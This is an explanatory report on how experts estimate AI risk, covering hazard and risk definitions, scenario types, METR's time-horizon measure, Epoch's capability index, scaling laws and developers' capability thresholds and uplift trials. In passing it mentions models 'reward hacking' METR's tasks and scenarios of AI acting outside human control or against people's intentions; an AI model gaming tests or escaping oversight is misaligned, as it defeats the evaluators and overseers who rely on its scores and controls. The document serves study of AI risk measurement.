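# Capability-based and scenario-based estimates of AI risk in expert assessments

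## What an estimate of AI risk contains

Expert assessments of AI risk are studies of how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm, how likely that harm is and how bad it could get. Most concern general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can do many kinds of task, such as large language models and the agents developers build on them. Experts mainly either measure what AI systems can do and extend the trend, or construct scenarios, which may be descriptions of a possible future or step-by-step paths from an AI capability to a harm.

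The best-known assessments come from a handful of bodies:

- The *International AI Safety Report* is a review of the evidence that governments started after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park; Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote its second edition.
- The UN's scientific panel on AI has 40 members and a mandate from the General Assembly. It published the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) in July, and a comprehensive report will follow in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).
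- The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, developed scenarios of AI in 2030 for the Safety Report.
- The Forecasting Research Institute worked on forecasts of AI capabilities for the same report.
- SaferAI is an organisation whose researchers try to put numbers on paths to harm.
- AI developers assess their own models, and twelve of them published or updated a safety framework in 2025.

These bodies overlap. Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir advised on the report and sit on the panel. Agreement between the two bodies' reports is therefore weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

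### Hazard, exposure, harm and risk

Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), which judges the safety of food and consumer products, uses a tiger to explain the difference between hazard and risk. In BfR's *Why a tiger is a hazard, but not necessarily a risk*, the tiger is a hazard wherever it lives because it can badly injure a person, but it poses little risk in a zoo enclosure and a great deal in the wild. Its bite and speed are the same in both places, so measuring them would not show whether it was going to hurt anybody.

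A hazard is anything with the potential to cause harm. Exposure is the extent to which people or things come into contact with it. Harm is the damage that occurs, and risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. The tiger's bite and speed correspond to what AI researchers call capabilities, meaning the tasks a system can perform and how well it performs them. Bengio and colleagues add "in specific conditions" to that definition, a phrase missing from the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The addition is small but useful because every score comes from a test run under particular conditions.

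Software security shows the same gap between capability and risk. Bengio and colleagues report that in one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. This figure measures capability, but whether anyone is harmed depends on who has the agent, which systems they attack, how fast the owners fix the flaws, and whether the owners ran the same agent first. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI, so the 77% is compatible with either a rise or a fall in successful attacks.

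Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, conclude that capabilities are sources of risk rather than risks themselves. A capability score is therefore an input to an estimate of risk. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, take the same view after a workshop with 22 experts. However, the two papers share two contributors, Papadatos and Malcolm Murray, both of SaferAI. Developers still commonly use capability as a proxy for risk, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes. They have a practical reason to do so, since modeling every possible path to harm is extremely hard.

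Exposure gets less attention than capability but can change the risk just as much. The United Nations panel gives the example of medicine, where general-purpose AI reduces the time staff spend on documentation. Reportedly, one in four chatbot conversations concerns health or wellness, so people also consult the same systems for what may amount to a diagnosis. The panel notes that the stakes differ between these uses even though the technology is identical.

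*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is one attempt to assess exposure. It surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which a panel answers a series of questionnaires and moves towards consensus. The survey split vulnerability into exposure (how far an actor's people, operations and assets interact with AI or depend on it) and sensitivity (how much the actor would suffer if the hazard materialised). For AI users, and for members of the public who are affected by AI without using it, the median rating was "highly" to "extremely" vulnerable on nearly all of 24 risks. These ratings are expert judgements, and the survey did not measure how often people come into contact with AI.

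*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that writers on AI often treat "hazard", "risk" and "threat" as interchangeable. Even careful definitions differ. Bengio and colleagues define a hazard as an event or activity. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose terms *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) applies to AI, defines it as a property, condition or state, such as high voltage. ISO places hazards in a wider class of "risk sources", which may give rise to risk alone or in combination. Combinations matter for AI because human misuse is also a risk source.

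### Putting likelihood and severity together

The simplest way to combine likelihood with severity is to multiply them. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a textbook chapter for engineers, gives the rule as E(d) = p × d, where p is the yearly probability of an undesired event, d is the damage it does, and E(d) is the expected damage per year. A flood that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would do €1 billion of damage has an expected damage of €1 million a year, the same as a burst pipe that is certain to do €1 million of damage every year. An insurer with large reserves and thousands of policies can perhaps treat the two alike. For a catastrophe that a society might not recover from, the average is a poor guide, because there may be no later years over which the losses average out.

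Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, kept the parts separate. They defined risk as a "set of triplets", and each triplet answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? In symbols, the risk is the whole list

{(s₁, l₁, x₁), (s₂, l₂, x₂), (s₃, l₃, x₃), …}

where s is a scenario, l its likelihood and x its consequences. From such a list an analyst can compute what the risk analyst Paté-Cornell describes as the probability distribution of the outcomes, which keeps the rare disaster visible next to the frequent nuisance. A qualitative assessment, by contrast, generally ends in adjectives: the risk is "small", or bigger than another one. A capability score by itself fills in none of the three entries, though it may inform all of them.

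Definitions of risk also differ in whose harm they count. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) explains that risk under the EU's AI Act combines the probability and severity of harm, with a focus on health, safety and fundamental rights. ISO's broader definition covers effects on an organisation's objectives, including good effects. A company could follow the ISO definition and focus on threats to its own revenue. Touzet and colleagues do not use the ISO definition because the dangers they study fall on society at large, not only on the developer.

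### Two meanings of "scenario"

In Kaplan and Garrick's triplet, a scenario is something that can happen and lead to a consequence. Many writers on AI use the word differently, and mixing the two meanings causes a lot of confusion about AI risk.

A futures scenario is a coherent description of how AI and the world might look at a later date, usually without a probability. The OECD's four scenarios for 2030, for example, range from stagnation to acceleration in AI progress.

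A risk scenario is a step-by-step causal path from a source of danger to a harm. Touzet and colleagues require it to include the initiating hazard, the conditions that must already hold, the events in between, the barriers that may work or fail, and the final harm. In one of their examples, a developer releases, without sufficient safeguards, a model that can write highly convincing phishing messages. The path can end in a minor disruption or in a widespread failure of the power grid, depending on whether anyone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method, and, if they do not, whether the attackers get into critical infrastructure.

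Both meanings occur in the same official documents. Bengio and colleagues present the OECD's futures and also write of "loss of control scenarios", which their glossary defines as scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. This definition describes an end state but not how it comes about, so the phrase falls somewhere between the two meanings.

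A reader who mistakes four futures for four forecasts may give each a quarter of the probability, which their authors never did. Another may take "stagnation" to mean that the risk is low, although existing systems could still be used in a terrible attack if AI stopped improving. A critic of a risk scenario may make the opposite mistake, showing that one path to catastrophe is implausible and concluding that the whole danger is refuted. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* distinguishes deterministic analysis, which considers the impact of a single risk scenario, from probabilistic analysis, which considers all possible scenarios with their likelihoods and impacts. In a probabilistic analysis, ruling out one scenario removes only that scenario's contribution to the total risk.

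A futures scenario can supply the conditions for a risk scenario, such as what an attacker's tools could do in 2030. The risk scenario can then trace what the attacker might achieve with them.

### Chance, missing knowledge and deep uncertainty

Every likelihood in the list is uncertain, but not always for the same reason. One reason is chance. Suppose a company knows from long experience that two employees in a hundred click on a certain type of fraudulent email. It still cannot tell which employees will click next time. More data will not remove this uncertainty, but anyone who knows the rate can plan around it.

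Now suppose the emails come from a new AI model and nobody knows the rate. The rate has a true value, and an experiment could estimate it more closely. This kind of uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, is called epistemic uncertainty. Touzet and colleagues consider it characteristic of advanced AI because the technology has little history, developers hold information that outsiders lack, and an AI model is produced by automatic optimisation over billions of numbers, with no blueprint from which an engineer could work out its behaviour. They add that attackers learn from failure, so their first 100 attempts shape the 101st. A statistician who treats the attempts as independent, like throws of a die, will therefore underestimate the chance of an eventual breach.

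Deep uncertainty is more severe. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know or cannot agree on how the system works, on the probabilities, or on how to value the possible outcomes. For example, if specialists disagree about whether fraud in 2030 will still depend on a person clicking on something, a survey of click rates will not settle the matter. According to *Managing deep uncertainty*, people in such conditions can list plausible futures but cannot rank them by likelihood.

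Much of the dispute over method depends on which of these conditions AI is in. If the problem is mostly missing knowledge, better tests and careful expert judgement should improve the estimates, and it makes sense to produce them early and revise them. If the problem is deep uncertainty, a single probability may give a false impression of agreement. Jackson and colleagues say that people contest both the structure of catastrophic AI risk scenarios and the values of key parameters, which sounds like deep uncertainty. They still want quantitative models, partly because building one makes the disagreements explicit.

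### No accident record, and the evidence dilemma

Motor insurers can price a policy because millions of drivers have already had accidents. Nuclear engineers never had many meltdowns to count. Jackson and colleagues recount that analysts in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 instead broke a catastrophic failure down into smaller events that people could observe, gave each a probability, and combined them. This method depends on knowing in advance how the plant can fail.

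AI has neither kind of record. The large catastrophes have not happened, and a general-purpose system has no fixed list of failures because people use it in ways its developers never imagined. It also doesn't consist of separate, well-understood parts whose failure rates an engineer could look up. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain databases of AI incidents. Jackson and colleagues value these databases but point to biased reporting, thin detail, and the difficulty of deciding how much of an incident to blame on the AI or its user. They also expect that once attackers use AI routinely and undetected, there will be no clean baseline of attacks without it, so nobody will be able to tell from past incidents how much AI added.

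Policymakers therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. If they act before the evidence of harm is firm, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait, they may get firm evidence only when the harm occurs. The United Nations panel gives more weight to the risk that evidence will come too late, though it judges the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable".

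Regulating AI too early and waiting too long both carry risks. Some early rules decide which models need risk management by the computing power used to train them. These rules have aged badly because developers have since learned to raise performance by using more computing power while the model works on an answer, so a model can become more capable without crossing the threshold. Waiting is risky because a major law typically takes years to draft and implement, while the best systems improve from month to month. Several developers faced this dilemma in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards without waiting for proof either way.

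Experts take four approaches to estimating AI risk. Some measure what AI systems can do and extrapolate the trend to a later date. Developers and some regulators use capability as a proxy for risk by setting capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they require stronger safeguards. Futures scenarios describe several possible worlds without assigning them probabilities. Risk modellers trace particular paths to harm and try to quantify each step.

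## The case for measuring capabilities and extending the trend

The case for measuring capabilities starts from the fact that there are no past AI catastrophes to count, but anyone with access to a model can give it a task and see whether it succeeds. The main practitioners are METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems; Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress; and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. They measure systems that already exist, and other people can repeat the tests.

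METR ran such a check on itself when it moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework that the UK institute developed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that, when tested in Vivaria, OpenAI's o3 model could handle tasks that take a person about 116 minutes, compared with 119 minutes in Inspect. On an earlier set of tasks, o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly higher in Vivaria, so the software around a model can affect its results. METR could find this out by running the tests again, but a forecast about 2030 can't be checked that way.

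Capabilities also tend to change before harms appear. Developers train and test a model before releasing it, and people, including criminals, then need time to learn what they can do with it. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes part of METR's work as early warning, and presents its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5 as a step towards judging the danger from near-future models as well as GPT-5 itself.

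Because laws take years to come into force, a government has to know roughly what AI will be able to do by then, and testing current models isn't enough to judge that. Extending the trend, or capability extrapolation, estimates future capabilities from two numbers, the current level of capability and its rate of improvement. A sceptic who finds the growth rate too high can put in a lower one and see what changes, which is hard to do with an expert's intuition. The method doesn't show whether good test results translate into real-world effects (the evaluation gap), but an analyst has to measure a capability before asking that question.

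### How METR builds a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure and put o3's 50% horizon at about 110 minutes. The minutes measure how difficult a task is, not how long o3 works on it. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

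METR's procedure, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, begins with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has a clear goal and a result that a computer can score. Each must also be a coherent piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's long tasks are typically more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals the next fault.

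METR then pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person succeeds in an hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates, mostly from experts.

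METR then connects the AI model to a "scaffold", software that gives it tools and lets it work step by step, and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers look for "reward hacks", in which the model gets the score without doing what the task asked, and correct the results.

METR now has, for each model, a list of tasks with a human time and a success rate. It fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to success against the logarithm of task length. One way to write the curve is

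p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log₂ t))

where t is the human time, p(t) is the model's chance of success, and b determines how much that chance drops each time the task doubles in length. The 50% horizon is the point where the exponent is zero, so log₂ t = a/b. For the 80% horizon, log₂ t = (a − ln 4)/b, which is always a shorter task.

A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its success rate can vary widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. When METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

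### Extending the line

The last step is to plot the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date, using the models that were the best of their time, and fit a straight line. A straight line on a logarithmic scale is exponential growth, so the forecast is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

where H₀ is the horizon today, t is the time from now, and d is the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the published version of their paper adds that growth may have accelerated since 2024. They attribute the longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to recover from mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use.

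METR also tried linear and hyperbolic curves on the data up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. It rejects a logistic curve, which would eventually level off, because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. That's reasonable, but the early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so a good exponential fit can't rule out a plateau later.

The doubling time depends heavily on the year the trend starts. METR's revised estimates are 196.5 days for models since 2019, 130.8 days for models since 2023, and 88.6 days for models since 2024.

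The projected horizon depends heavily on the doubling time. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Over the 58 months from then to December 2030, a seven-month doubling time gives 58/7 ≈ 8.3 doublings and a horizon of 12 × 2^8.3, or roughly 3,700 hours. A four-month doubling time gives 14.5 doublings and a horizon of roughly 280,000 hours.

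| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Doublings by December 2030 | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Rounded long-run rate | 8.3 | 3,700 hours |
| 196.5 days | Models since 2019 | 9.0 | 6,100 hours |
| 130.8 days | Models since 2023 | 13.5 | 139,000 hours |
| 4 months | Possible faster rate since 2024 | 14.5 | 278,000 hours |
| 88.6 days | Models since 2024 | 19.9 | 12 million hours |

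At 2,000 working hours a year, the project in the first row would take one person just under two years, and the project in the fourth would take about 140 years. Even the first two rows, which differ mostly because of rounding, are 2,400 hours apart.

The starting value matters far less than the doubling time. In February, *AGI Progress Journal* (2026) reported METR's initial estimate of a 14.5-hour horizon for Opus 4.6. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. Starting from 14.5 hours instead of 12 would raise every figure in the last column by 21%, while replacing the seven-month doubling time with the four-month one raises the result 74-fold.

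The disagreement looks much smaller if the question is when AI will reach a given level. A task of one working month is about 167 hours, or 3.8 doublings from 12 hours. The horizon would reach that length in spring 2028 at the slower rate and in spring 2027 at the faster one. For a policymaker preparing for AI that can do a month's work, the disagreement is therefore about a year, which is more manageable than a factor of 74. The largest figures in the table have no practical meaning, because it isn't feasible to measure how long a professional takes on a 140-year project.

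### How the choice of tasks changes the trend

In January 2026, METR expanded its task suite from 170 tasks to 228, removing some old tasks and correcting others. The AI models hadn't changed, but the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the trend since 2023 became steeper, and the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty, and it considers the new suite an improvement, but a different reasonable choice of tasks could change the rate again.

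Any extrapolation must start from the upper end of the curve, which has the least data behind it because long tasks are expensive to time. The revised suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had human timings for only five of them. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. In May 2026, on the day it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR put a warning on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

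METR has been trying to raise the limit on what its tests can measure. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. METR's updated tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress has been clearest on work that a computer can check, which is also the easiest work to train models on.

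The human completion times also have problems. METR's professionals lack the background knowledge of someone who does the job every day, so METR thinks its times are probably too long for an experienced employee. Counting only successful attempts may make the times for hard tasks too short, because people who would have taken longest may have given up.

A model's time horizon also depends on the success rate required. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, and that b in the curve above is 0.6 (an invented figure, though not an extreme one). The same model's 80% horizon is then about 2.4 hours, and its 99% horizon is under four minutes. A 50% success rate may be good enough for someone who can easily check the result and try again, but not for someone whose first failure would do great damage. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, all very short,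 and one faulty task could distort the result. It expects the trend at higher reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which have been very similar to each other. That is plausible, but it hasn't been measured.

Evidence from other kinds of work gives some support to the growth rate measured in software, but much less to the length of the horizon. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, often with less robust data. METR found similar exponential trends but different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A 12-hour horizon in software is therefore weak evidence of how long a task the same model could complete in a laboratory or a law firm.

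### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI instead uses benchmarks that others have already built. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and most become useless for comparison within a few years or even months, once the best models get nearly everything right. As a result, two models from different years may never have been scored on the same benchmark.

Exam boards have a similar problem when students sit papers of different difficulty, and they solve it with a method from educational statistics, item response theory. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted it to AI. If an old model and a newer one both took test A, and the newer one also took test B along with the latest model, the overlaps make it possible to place all three models and both tests on one scale. The result is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and its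 central formula, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives it, is

performance(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^−α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how sharply the benchmark separates models near that point. In Epoch's example, ARC-AGI and WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but a model whose capability rises from 140 to 150 would go from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI and only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

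Ho and colleagues fitted the first version to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, while Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the number of benchmarks at 41. The statistical model estimates all capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, and now gives a range of plausible values for each. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score of 150 therefore has no meaning on its own, but a 10-point difference should represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale.

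The calculation uses no release dates or computing budgets, yet the best scores rise in nearly straight lines over time. Epoch AI finds that the best scores rise by 14 points a year for "reasoning models", which work through intermediate steps before answering, compared with 6 points a year for earlier models. Extending the reasoning-model trend to 1 January 2027 gives a score of about 170, with a 90% prediction interval from 166 to 176.

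The index broadly agrees with METR's measure. Ho and colleagues found that it predicted the logarithm of the time horizon well (R² = 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit). According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon when the index came out. If that still holds, a rise of 14 points a year corresponds to a doubling every 4.3 months, close to METR's rate since 2023. This supports the faster rates, but the two measures are not fully independent. Both draw largely on coding, mathematics and similar work, so training aimed at those areas could raise both together.

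Combining many benchmarks doesn't remove the faults they share. Developers can choose which scores to publish, so Epoch AI also runs its own tests and uses independent leaderboards. Developers can also tune models to well-known benchmarks, which is harder to counter. A single number also hides specialisation. Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Epoch's *Domain-specific ECI* therefore recalculates the scores for areas such as software engineering and mathematics, to show how much the choice of benchmarks matters.

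### Scaling laws and pretraining loss

Time horizons and the ECI both measure what a finished system can do. An older kind of extrapolation applies to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a piece of text, often a word or part of one).

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Do the same for every token in a text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average them:

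L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(correct token)

L is the loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that this loss falls as a power law in computing power, data and model size, in plots that the podcast CoRecursive reproduces. For computing power C, the basic form is L = k × C^−α. If α were 0.05, each tenfold increase in computing power would cut the loss by about 11%. A developer can train several small models, fit the line, and estimate the loss of a large one before paying to train it. This is also capability extrapolation, but over computing power instead of time.

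Such a scaling law assumes a fixed training method, but developers keep improving theirs. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability has fallen about sixfold a year, although their estimates for individual families of models range from no improvement to fiftyfold. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested public training methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025 on very small models. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. If those gains multiply, they total about 44-fold over six years, or less than twofold a year. Tests of public methods on small models may leave out much of what the leading companies have learned, but the gap between the two estimates shows how poorly outsiders can measure one of the main drivers of the trend.

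Companies rarely publish their loss figures, but on 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which OpenAI had kept out of their training. Pachocki argued that developers should use loss to compare models and inform shared safety standards.

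Two days later, Cotra and Denain (2026) published METR's reading of the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token grew at about 2% a year before the break and 17% a year after it. The acceleration is surprising because, under a power law, the loss should fall by a constant percentage each year if computing power grows by a constant factor, so the yearly drop should slowly get smaller.

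The exact figure is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the multiple ranges from about four to ten, depending on how one fits the lines. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the code sample is small and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, which the chart may not correct for. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

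Loss also misses much of the improvement in capabilities. Mowshowitz points out that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, yet the ECI rose by 27 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) similarly reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models practise on tasks and learn from the results. Anyone who had relied on loss alone in 2025 would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI's progress had nearly stopped.

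### When the trend breaks

Extrapolating a trend assumes that its rate will continue, and the rate has changed at least once. Ho and colleagues found a break in the capability trend in April 2024, after which scores rose 1.95 times as fast. In simulations, their method usually detected a doubling of the rate within two to three months. It also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none, so a single detection is weak evidence that the trend has accelerated.

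Epoch AI looked for the 2024 acceleration in four measures and found it in three. The exception was based on WeirdML, where a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that kind of setting. If so, part of the acceleration is specific to the settings in which developers train their models, and forecasters should hesitate to extend it to very different work.

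The trend may have broken a second time in late 2025. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily check this estimate, so it lacks the advantage of a number that other people can retest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

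The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a less dramatic explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, and argues that the 2024 break in the ECI was a break in OpenAI's models, which then led the field. Anthropic's models had no such break until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. On this reading, each company got one acceleration from large-scale reinforcement learning. This matters for forecasts because a one-time change in method gives a steeper straight line, whereas AI that speeds up AI research could keep making the line steeper.

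OpenAI's loss figures can be read in the same two ways. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If that is right, the steep part of the curve reflects delayed progress, and extending it through 2027 would be a mistake. Pachocki, by contrast, thinks a burst of advances in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

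The other measures are inconclusive. Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. In a research note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output when working on a problem, which can raise benchmark scores even when the loss hardly changes. Anthropic's own loss curve, now released in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also seems to fall faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The two companies used different test data, so their curves aren't directly comparable.

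## The case for capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk

A trend line shows how fast AI is improving, but not how capable it has to become before it is dangerous. Developers define that level with capability thresholds. They set these out in frontier safety frameworks, which are company policies that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches certain abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frameworks in late 2023, and more than a dozen companies had one by June 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so it is a better source on what companies do than on whether those measures are sufficient.

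### From a threat to a threshold

The frameworks start with threats that are severe, plausible, hard to reverse, and clearly greater with AI than with existing tools such as search engines. This excludes most of the harm AI can do. "Severe" has no agreed definition, but it usually means harm to very many people or tens of billions of dollars in damage. Companies have largely settled on the same list of threats: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, major cyberattacks, and AI systems that act against people's intentions or rapidly improve themselves.

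The next step is to ask why the harm hasn't already happened. A small group that wants to make a biological weapon may have money and published papers but still fail because nobody in it can do the laboratory work. If experts agree that this lack of skill is the bottleneck, a model that supplies the skill would remove the main obstacle. The threshold describes the ability to do so. Meta, for example, gives "PhD level proficiency in biology" as a capability that could be essential to such a plot.

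The developer decides in advance how it will respond if the model has the ability, for example by adding safeguards, restricting access or stopping development. It then tests the model. The Frontier Model Forum separates this capability threshold from a later test of whether the risk is acceptable with the safeguards in place. A model that crosses the threshold can therefore still go on sale if it passes the later test.

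The best argument for capability thresholds is that developers can use them without knowing much about the world outside the laboratory. Nobody knows how many groups would attempt a biological attack next year, but a developer can test before release whether its model can guide a novice through a laboratory procedure, and choose safeguards based on the result. Setting thresholds in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that the danger was exaggerated once it has a profitable model ready to launch. And developers don't have to pay for safeguards on weaker models that don't need them.

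### Tests for dangerous abilities

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three common types of assessment, which differ mainly in cost and realism.

A relative capability assessment compares a new model with one that the developer has already judged. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model that was safe without special safeguards, the developer can clear it within days. If it scores about the same as a model that needed safeguards, the developer can apply the same ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reached a conclusion of this kind in May 2026, finding that the model's capabilities did not exceed those of the company's most capable model. The method takes little work, but any mistake in judging the older model carries over to the newer one.

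A bottleneck assessment tests the ability that experts think attackers lack. Testers might ask the model to work out why a virology experiment failed and compare its answers with those of specialists. This can take a few days to a couple of weeks.

In a threat simulation, an AI agent or human participants work through a long stretch of the attack, with harmless substitutes for the dangerous parts. The Forum considers it the most direct widely available measure of risk, but it costs too much to repeat for every model.

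When the danger is human misuse, the usual form of simulation is a controlled uplift trial. Uplift is how much more a person achieves with AI help than with other available tools. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one that Anthropic ran, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric. In its simplest form, the result is

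U = S(with AI) − S(without AI)

where S is a group's average score. The control group is essential. If both groups write good plans, the internet was enough, and the model added little however impressive its answers looked. Of the seven developers the institute compared in July 2025, it listed such a trial only for Anthropic.

Trials of this size can easily miss a real effect. If none of ten people with AI help completes a task, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. The setting can also make the task too easy, because organisers supply a clear goal and sometimes a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

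### The rule-out argument

Capability thresholds get most of their force from a simple argument. If a harm requires a certain step, the attackers can't take that step themselves, and the AI system can't take it for them or teach them how, then the harm can't come about through that system. In symbols, if p₁ to pₙ are the chances of completing each step once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of completing the whole path is

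P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

and this can never be larger than the smallest of the p's. A tester who shows that one necessary step remains out of reach can ignore all the others. For a field with no accident record, that saves an enormous amount of work.

The argument is weaker when the bottleneck step is very hard rather than impossible. In an invented example, an attack has five steps, and attackers have an even chance at each of the first four and a 1 in 1,000 chance at the last. They succeed about once in 16,000 attempts. With a model that makes the first four steps certain but doesn't help with the fifth, they succeed once in 1,000 attempts, 16 times as often. Ruling out help with the bottleneck therefore limits how high the risk can go, but it doesn't show that the model leaves the risk unchanged.

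The argument also holds only if the experts picked a step that lies on every route to the harm. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that fails a test of its ability to invent new biological threats but still helps an attacker in a way that nobody tested.

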